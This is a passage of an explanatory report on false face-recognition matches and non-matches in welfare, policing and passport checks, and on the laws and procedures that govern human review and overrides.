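The number of eligible people in the official figures fell by 5.4 million, or 11%, between August 2025 and June 2026. Some of the fall is probably ordinary turnover, as children grow older and mothers stop nursing, and the ministry may have changed how it counts "active" people. The rest could be false entries that the system was meant to remove, or real beneficiaries like the women at Neelam's centre. The totals would look the same either way, so the ministry would need to trace a sample of the deleted names to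 tell which they were.

### The case about fraud, and the change of February 2026

The government mainly argues that the checks stop food from going to people who don't exist or have registered twice. According to 5 Dariya News, the minister, Annpurna Devi, told members of parliament in August 2025 that face matching would ensure that only genuine beneficiaries received food. The Week's *OTP face recognition for take-home ration to be rolled out across UP* (2025) reports that the state government of Uttar Pradesh made a similar case for combining the face match with a phone code.

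A ministry might remove the "skip" button because a dishonest worker could invent a mother, press "skip" twice a month and sell the packets. An override that depends only on the worker's word doesn't protect against fraud by that worker, even though honest workers are best able to recognise a genuine mother.

How much fraud there was to prevent is much less clear. Rizwan reports that the ministry has published no figures on fraudulent claims the system has stopped. The economist Reetika Khera, who studies Indian welfare programmes, says there is no rigorous evidence of how much food is being diverted. Without that evidence, nobody can compare the food saved with the food withheld, though fraud may still be common. A face check at the centre also can't stop theft from a warehouse or lorry before the food arrives.

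The ministry could allow overrides and still reduce the risk of worker fraud by requiring a second person to approve each one. An update on 11 February 2026 introduced a limited form of this check. It lets workers register pregnant and nursing women with a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card instead of Aadhaar, once a supervisor has approved the document. This could help women with phone problems like Renu's.

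But according to Rizwan, the new route still requires face recognition. The app makes both e-KYC and face capture compulsory for a baby under six months registered through the father's or a guardian's Aadhaar. Supervisors can now accept another document, but apparently not a worker's identification of a person when the face match fails.

The ministry offers some other options when face matching fails. A woman who can't travel to the centre can nominate someone to collect for her, and the app can match faces offline where the signal is poor. Neither clearly helps a woman who is standing in front of the worker and doesn't match. There is also a telephone helpline, but Preeti and other women told Rizwan they had never heard of it. Preeti had a healthy baby in December and was still not on the list when Rizwan's report appeared in March.

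### A courier and a human review

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his work in 2021 after the company's selfie checks failed to match him. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. His case raises the question of what human review adds if the person being checked cannot give the reviewer evidence.

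Uber has said its checks include human review, and has disputed that automated face matching was why he lost access. The Commission was concerned that he had not had an effective way to challenge the decision. Uber reached a financial settlement with him in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the checks had discriminated against him or whether a reviewer had made a mistake.

Manjang could have provided the best evidence by showing his face and identity documents to somebody in person. Uber had the authority to restore his account. A mistaken restoration might have let a stranger deliver food under his name, but wrongly refusing cost him his income. If a reviewer saw only the selfies and the stored photograph, they were comparing unfamiliar faces and may already have known the system's answer. In the experiments described earlier, people often failed to correct a wrong answer under those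 conditions.

### When a match counts for more than a document

American immigration officers have faced the opposite conflict, in which the software reports a match but the person being identified has evidence that it is wrong. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an officer could trust the app's match over evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate.

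In a letter that EPIC (2025) sent to the Department of Homeland Security, civil liberties groups make a similar claim more cautiously. They write that officers "apparently have the discretion" to treat a match as definitive despite contrary evidence, and cite a press report. Thompson's account is also second-hand, so neither source establishes what ICE's written instructions say. The department has defended the app as lawful and said it uses a high matching threshold, but a high threshold doesn't settle what an officer should do when a document contradicts a match.

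Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If a search covered all of them at a false match rate of one in 100 million, it would produce about 12 false matches on average. The real number could be much lower, because the app may search only part of the collection and many images show the same people. But street photographs are likely to be worse than the portraits testers use to measure such rates, which could raise the number.

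In one reported case, the app returned two different names for the same woman. At least one of the results must have been wrong, unless the databases hold one person under two names. An officer who took every match as definitive would have had to accept both.

A birth certificate is not proof either, so an officer has good reason to check one. Bloomberg News reports that Mobile Fortify also draws on fingerprint data, which could settle some of these conflicts in minutes. The officer can decide whether to look further, which would take a little time, but a mistake could lead to the person stopped losing their liberty.

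EPIC notes that two other agencies in the same department, Customs and Border Protection (which developed the app) and the agency that screens airline passengers, look at federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. A traveller at an airport can therefore use a document to correct a mistaken match, while someone stopped on the street may not be able to.

Police have disbelieved identity documents in this way before. The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, a blog post critical of police, describes a September 2023 case in which a casino in Reno, Nevada, reported a man as a trespasser because its cameras had matched his face. He showed the police a Real ID, a licence issued under federal security standards, but they believed the software.

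### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In Jacksonville, Florida, the investigating officer allegedly had the contrary evidence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out the case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who is suing the police. The details below are his allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

On 2 November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used a mobile phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The picture was small and partly in shadow, with the face turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features", apparently without saying how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

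The officer in charge telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

The restaurant manager had already described the suspect as a regular customer she had seen several times. This should have counted heavily in Dillon's favour, since few people are regulars at a restaurant 300 miles from home. The officer also learned that licence plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around that date. That is weaker evidence, because cameras can miss a car and a person can travel by other means. The scar could have settled the question in a good picture, but this one may have been too poor to show it.

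None of this appeared in the officer's application for an arrest warrant, according to the complaint. The application did include the 93% figure and the manager's choice of Dillon from six photographs. The manager knew the suspect by sight and had written that she was "100% percent sure", but her choice was much weaker as separate evidence than it may have seemed. The search had picked Dillon because he resembled the suspect, and the police had picked the other five people because they resembled Dillon. An innocent man chosen this way is likely to look more like the suspect than anyone else in the set.

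Dillon was arrested in August 2024, spent a night in jail and faced months of prosecution before the charges were dropped. The officer had the authority to stop the case, because his department's written policy treated search results only as leads. Stopping would have left him without a suspect, and looking further would have required tedious work, such as checking older footage for the regular customer or asking McDonald's for its mobile order records. The officer was promoted to corporal in December 2024.

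### Evidence that nobody looked for

Jalil Richardson's case involved the same sheriff's office but a different failure. On 2 April 2025, a man sold a stolen car for $30,000 in a Jacksonville car park. A face search of surveillance footage gave an 85% match to Richardson, who lived in North Carolina. According to Action News Jax, a local broadcaster, the buyer and his brother had both spent about half an hour with the seller, and each picked Richardson from a set of photographs.

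Atlanta Black Star reports that Richardson spent a month in a North Carolina jail and another 50 days in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina when the car was sold. There is no sign that the police had seen the timesheets before they arrested him, but detectives could have asked his employer for them before seeking a warrant. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida. He told Action News Jax that he had lost his job and his home as a result, and that two of his children were no longer in his custody.

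The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, and points to the two witnesses. They had a much longer look at the seller than most witnesses get. But the search had supplied the suspect for both sets of photographs, so their answers were not independent of it. The ACLU of Georgia counts at least seven wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the falsely matched person from a photo lineup. The list can't show how often face searches lead to the wrong person, because nobody has a comparable count of the searches that led to the right one.

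The office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating" of how similar two patterns are. An 85% score does not mean an 85% chance that two pictures show the same man. Without the false match rate for that score and the number of faces searched, the detectives could not tell how strongly the score supported a match.

Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, was arrested in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, after another false match. The Civil Rights Lawyer says that she spent months in jail without anyone checking whether she was the woman they wanted. The Fargo police could have checked where she had been before asking another state to arrest her, and the delay would have been minor compared with the harm to her.

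A third Jacksonville case became public in September 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the report, who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by court order after a wrongful arrest. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the lead officer had relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully, but had not acted dishonestly.

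Prosecutors did not add the officer to their list of officers whose testimony may be unreliable. Their spokesman said the list is generally for dishonesty or arrests, "not for mistakes". Shalu had no similar assurance when she gave a new mother a packet of food after three failed scans.

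## What do professional procedures and laws require when the two conflict?

The passport officer needs to know whether the rules allow a renewal despite the non-match, and the applicant needs to know how she could contest a refusal. Few written rules directly address either question. Most rules restrict what police may do after a match, because police have jailed people because of wrong matches, and leave each office to work out what its officers may do after a non-match.

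### Forensic guidance on a system's result

Much of the American guidance starts with the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which drafts guidelines for people who compare faces professionally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, FISWG is one of several groups that support the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST administers. In 2023, FISWG's drafts included a guide to using facial comparisons as leads and another to one-to-one face comparison, as Biometric Update reported in *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*.

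The digital-evidence group SWGDE, which refers readers to FISWG for details, holds that neither a face search nor an examiner's comparison provides a positive identification. SWGDE says agencies should treat both as investigative leads, have trained staff review them, and gather other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. By the same reasoning, if an examiner's answer at the passport counter is "same" and the network's is "different", neither would automatically override the other.

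SWGDE is writing about searches that return a list of candidates, though, and does not discuss the case where the right person is not on the list. An investigator could follow its advice perfectly and check every candidate carefully without considering that the right person might be missing.

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) recommends that examiners compare faces feature by feature in every kind of work. They may lay one picture over another only as an aid, and should not try to establish identity by measuring distances and angles in photographs, because research found that such measurements give inconsistent results. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) also advises feature-by-feature comparison, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

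How much checking a comparison gets depends on its purpose. OSAC expects a second examiner to verify an examination prepared for court. A second examiner is optional for the less rigorous reviews that support investigations. Verification is rare for quick assessments at checkpoints, and staff often keep no record of them. A passport officer's quick comparison of two photographs is an assessment, so a person can lose a passport based on the least-checked of these three types.

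OSAC's guide also leaves out recognition algorithms, as does ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison*, which would turn the same text into a formal standard. The guide covers how to compare features such as ears, but not what an examiner should do after learning that a network disagrees.

The colleague who went to school with the applicant fits awkwardly into this guidance too. OSAC accepts that people recognise familiar faces more accurately than unfamiliar ones, but it does not accept overall recognition as a method of comparison. That is reasonable for an examiner, who has never met the people in the pictures. The colleague's evidence still has some value, and the office should take a statement from her as it would from any other witness, without presenting her impression as a forensic finding.

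### How border agencies arrange a second opinion

Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Facial Image Comparison*, describe how examiners at the Canada Border Services Agency, the Danish National ID Centre and the Swedish Migration Agency handled the same invented case. In all three agencies, a case manager who is also a trained examiner checks that the photographs are good enough to use, removes background information that might bias the work, and decides the order in which the examiners will see the photographs. Two examiners then compare the faces independently. The agencies agreed that an examiner should study every photograph on its own before comparing any of them, so that details noticed in one don't shape what the examiner sees in the next.

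The test case had one reference photograph and two sets of questioned photographs, one of the same person and one of someone else. All six examiners got both comparisons right and gave the same strength of opinion, +2 for the first set and −2 for the second on a scale from −3 to 3. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of how often such examiners err, because the test had only two comparisons, of moderate difficulty, and the agencies meet regularly to align their methods.

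The examiners' notes are more useful to a passport office than their score. In the same-person comparison, three examiners recorded the facial marks as dissimilar and the other three as inconclusive. Three also thought the neck looked broader in the questioned pictures and attributed this to age. They gave these observations little or no weight because the photographs were poor or ageing could explain the difference. An officer who treated one apparent difference as decisive would have rejected a genuine match.

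The exercise also showed that the procedure is hard to follow fully. One agency didn't have the staff for a separate case manager, so one of its examiners knew the full background of the case. The same agency used the same reference photograph in the first and second comparisons, which the group identified as a possible source of bias. The group found no sign that either departure from the procedure had changed the result.

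Agencies can also word the same score differently. On one agency's scale, +2 means "moderate support" for the conclusion that the images show the same person, while on another's it means "strong support". An office that receives an opinion from another agency therefore needs that agency's scale as well as the phrase.

All three scales have an inconclusive result at zero, for findings that don't support either answer. The scales don't specify what an office should do next if the network has reported "different people", and the office could easily let the network's answer stand by default. Suppose 99 applicants in 100 are genuine, the network has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5%, and an inconclusive finding is equally likely for genuine applicants and impostors. The finding then doesn't change the odds after the non-match, which are 99 × 0.05 to 1, or about 5 to 1 in the applicant's favour.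 Refusing everyone in this position would turn away about five genuine applicants for each impostor.

British guidance comes closest to addressing a false non-match. The Home Office (2026) issued instructions on 28 August for staff who want to search its passport and immigration photographs. The immigration system labels possible matches high, medium or low, and officers must treat the label as "not definitive". They must compare the faces themselves and confirm any match with another officer. The guidance also warns that a person's photograph may be in the database even when a search finds no match.

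That warning is correct, and it is missing from the American documents. But the Home Office requires a second officer only for a match. A colleague could catch a wrong match before anyone acts on it, but no one has to recheck a search that found nobody. The guidance also covers only searches, so it has no instructions for an officer at a renewal counter. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service mentions a manual check by an official as a way to verify a traveller's identity. This gives the traveller a second chance, but the Sydney tests of passport officers showed that manual checks can be unreliable.

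### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must deliver such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation".

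This would make it hard to sell a high-risk system with no way to override its answer. But it wouldn't tell an officer when to do so, or stop a supervisor from punishing one who did. Another article helps somewhat by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part, since volunteers in the labelling experiments followed wrong labels even after researchers told them to ignore the labels.

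Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, which includes many police searches. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU and member states can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such searches matter most, if they consider it disproportionate. The law also doesn't require the two people to work without knowing the system's answer, so they may both make the same mistake after seeing its match.

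The two-person rule protects only against false matches, because it applies only when a system has identified somebody. If the system misses the person, there is no identification to confirm and no duty to check further.

The passport counter falls outside the category. The AI Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out three conditions for remote identification. The system must be meant to identify people, do so without their active involvement, and compare them with a reference database. A system at a passport counter meets neither of the first two, because the applicant sits down in front of the camera and gives her name. A door sensor that people knowingly use is also outside the category, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk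 AI under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines are drafts and not strictly binding, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues note in *AI Act Update* (2026), but they will influence regulators.

One argument for this exclusion is that a person who takes part in a check knows it is happening and can usually try again, whereas someone whom a camera picks out in a crowd may never find out. The European Commission also cites the feeling of surveillance as a reason for the stricter category, and verification causes less of it. But a false non-match is no less harmful to someone who cooperates fully, as the mothers in Bihar did when they took off their headscarves and wiped their faces.

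Some verification systems may still count as high-risk because the AI Act separately lists systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. A European version of India's ration check might fall into that category. Its owner could claim an exemption by arguing that the face match is only a preparatory step for a human decision. That argument would be difficult to make under the draft guidelines, because the exemption does not cover systems meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case.

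None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this list of uses. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a search system today may therefore have more than three years before the two-person rule binds it. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

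### When a human decision is only a formality

Europeans who fail a one-to-one check have some protection under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on biometric data used to identify someone, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case suitable safeguards.

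Refusing a passport clearly has significant effects, so whether the rule applies depends largely on the word "solely". An office could have an officer press "refuse" whenever the screen shows a non-match and call the result a human decision, but two rulings from 2023 make that description harder to defend.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a contract, even though the lender made the final decision. A face-matching company might be in a similar position if an office nearly always follows its scores, but this is an inference from a case about loans, and a court could treat face matching differently.

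In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. On this reasoning, an office can't satisfy the law just by adding a person who approves whatever the system reports.

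An office's own records could show whether its officers actually review the network's rejections or just approve them. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, about 83% of the people the network rejected were genuine. If the officers had upheld every rejection for a year, they would have corrected none of those mistakes. A high rate of agreement is suspicious when the known error rates imply many mistakes and the reviewers find none, but it is expected when the network's non-matches are mostly right.

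Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human had a "meaningful" part in taking it. Organisations have more freedom to automate significant decisions, provided people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The limits remain tighter for sensitive data, which include biometric data used to identify someone. Criminal investigations have separate data protection rules in both Britain and the EU, so Article 22 would not have applied to the police cases described earlier.

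### American limits on arrests and refusals

American rules vary by agency, city and state, and the best known come from a settlement that binds only the Detroit police. They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face search wrongly matched a shop's surveillance picture to his old driving licence photograph. Under the settlement he reached with the city in June 2024, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone. Before they put someone identified by a face search into a photo lineup, they must have independent evidence connecting that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit past cases in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

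The rule about lineups addresses the right problem. In Florida, it would have required detectives to have a reason besides the search result to show witnesses the photographs of Dillon and Richardson. But it doesn't require detectives to reconsider a suspect whom a search has missed.

EPIC quotes a 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive that prohibits agencies from using a face identification "as the sole basis" for enforcement action. If the directive still applies, an officer who treated a Mobile Fortify match as final would violate department policy. In November 2025, people outside the department could not be sure that it still applied, and EPIC and other groups asked the department to confirm that it did or publish its replacement.

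A 2020 Washington State law comes closer to the passport case because it covers verification as well as identification. When a state or local agency uses face recognition to make decisions with significant effects, such as refusing someone food, housing or health care, a trained person with the authority to change the decision must review it. The law makes some exceptions, including one for the state's driver licensing department. The review requirement would apply to a false non-match as much as to a false match, because it depends on the decision's effect on the person.

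### An order of steps for a disputed non-match

No single document covers what the passport officer should do, but an office can put together a procedure from the guidance, the laws and the research. The last column of the table shows what each step is based on.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The officer compares the photographs and records an answer before seeing the network's | Experiments on bias, though without a proven gain in accuracy |
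| The office rechecks the photographs and the file | Tests of image quality, cropping and mislabelled records |
| A case manager looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the face | Reasoning about independent errors, and past cases |
| A second examiner, who has seen neither answer, compares the photographs | Experiments on examiners and on combining judgements; convention for the details |
| The office decides and writes down its reasons | Convention and law |
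| The office offers the applicant another way to prove who she is | Convention and law |

The software must hold back its result until the officer has entered an opinion and a level of confidence. Edakoth and colleagues distinguish this arrangement from the more usual one, in which the person reviews the algorithm's decision. The main benefit of holding back the result is a clear record of two separate judgements. In the passport case, the officer has already seen the non-match and should write this down so that nobody later counts the officer's opinion as independent.

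The officer takes a new picture, checks how the software cropped it, and saves the score from each attempt, up to a preset number of attempts. The office should also check that the old photograph belongs in the applicant's file. In the exercise that Dutot and colleagues describe, one agency accepted the submitter's word that certain pictures showed the same person, while another formally compared them first. If the file contains a stranger's photograph, the network and the examiner could both judge the faces correctly, and the office would still wrongly refuse the applicant.

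*Looking beyond the face.* A case manager should collect any fingerprints, continuous records or statements from people who know the applicant, and withhold them from the second examiner for now. Fingerprints might make the second examiner unnecessary, so it makes sense to try the quickest and most reliable check first. An office could take this step and the next in whichever order is convenient, or do both at once.

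A second examiner should receive the photographs without the applicant's name, the network's result, the officer's opinion or the colleague's statement. If the office sends only disputed non-matches, though, the examiner will soon realise that the network has rejected every pair. The office can prevent this by mixing in pairs that the network accepted and some whose true answer the office knows. The known pairs would also show how accurate the examiner is. One of the border agencies did something similar when it put the test case into its ordinary workload without telling its examiners.

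The evidence for using a separate second judgement is much stronger than the evidence for any particular way of organising one. The agencies' rules on what the examiner may know follow from experiments on bias, but the small exercise found no difference between the agency that ran the case blind and those that did not.

This may not require many extra staff. Suppose an office handles a million renewals a year from genuine applicants and falsely rejects 0.61% of them, the rate for the median algorithm on old mugshots. If all 6,100 cases reached an examiner and each took 26 minutes, the average time in the European test, the total would be about 2,600 hours, or less than two full-time jobs. Difficult cases take much longer, and rejected impostors would add to the number, but a new photograph would resolve many cases before an examiner saw them.

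*Deciding and giving reasons.* A single person should see all the information only at this point, and should weigh all of it, including how common impostors are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The written reasons should let a stranger follow the decision. For example, the file might record that two new photographs scored 0.47 and 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50, that an examiner who knew neither answer gave +2, and that the colleague has met the applicant every year since school. NIST lists separate OSAC guides on how to express opinions and on the minimum documentation for a comparison, added to its registry in June 2023 and February 2024. There is little evidence that writing down reasons makes decisions more accurate, but it lets the applicant answer them and an auditor check them.

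*Offering another way.* If the office still has doubts, it should tell the applicant what would resolve them and give her time to provide it. A temporary document could limit the harm in the meantime. Any alternative way to prove her identity must not require the same face match again, which India's new registration route apparently does. NIST's rules for online logins require an option without biometrics, and a passport office has more reason than a website to provide one.

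The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies of photographs, examiners and reviewers. An office that adopted them could compare its error rates before and after, using a sample of cases with fingerprints. This would give it information that the published guidance lacks.

### Keeping overrides honest

Making it easier for officers to overrule the network also makes it easier for a dishonest officer to sell a passport or help a friend. India's ministry could cite this danger as a reason for removing the "skip" button. Honest people may also show favouritism. The colleague from school knows the applicant's face best but also has the most obvious reason to want her to succeed.

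As a first safeguard, the colleague can give a signed statement, but neither she nor the officer who asked her for it should approve the renewal. If software assigns the second examiner at random from another office, a corrupt officer can't choose an accomplice. The Home Office applies a modest version of this safeguard to searches by normally requiring a more senior member of staff to approve a request before it goes to the passport or fingerprint team.

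A log makes later checks possible. The Home Office requires its staff to record who requested a search, the date, whether it was authorised and the outcome, and to keep that record for up to six years. For an override, the office should add the score, the threshold, the officer's first answer and the evidence behind the decision. It might also need to keep the log for longer, because a British adult passport lasts ten years and a six-year record could be gone before anyone discovers at the next renewal that two different people had used the same name. The Home Office warns that a face comparison can expose someone who has changed gender or escaped a violent partner. Longer storage adds to that risk, so access to the log should be narrow.

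An auditor can then recheck a random sample of overrides against fingerprints or other strong evidence. The table shows the chance of finding at least one fraudulent override, assuming the auditor recognises every fraud in the sample.

| Share of overrides rechecked | Officer commits 1 fraud | Officer commits 4 | Officer commits 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 68% | 99.7% |
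| 50% | 50% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

Checking a sample of overrides works well against an officer who sells passports regularly, but it can easily miss one who does it once. Risky overrides therefore need a second person's approval beforehand, for example when the match score is near zero and no evidence beyond the face supports the applicant. When the score is just below the threshold and the fingerprints match, a log entry and occasional sampling should be enough.

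Comparing officers can also help, but an officer who overrides three times as many non-matches as the others may be corrupt or may work at the counter with the worst lighting. Auditors should therefore compare officers who use the same equipment and serve similar applicants. They should also check whose non-matches each officer overrides, because totals alone won't show whether an officer accepts applicants from one group and rejects applicants from another with similar scores.

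The audit has to include the non-matches that officers upheld. If officers can get into trouble only for overriding the system, agreeing with it will always be the safe choice, and the office's disciplinary rules will recreate automation bias. Auditors should treat refusing a genuine applicant without taking a new photograph as seriously as a careless override. An officer who followed the steps and recorded honest reasons should not be punished for turning out to be wrong, or other officers will refuse genuine applicants like the woman with the scar.
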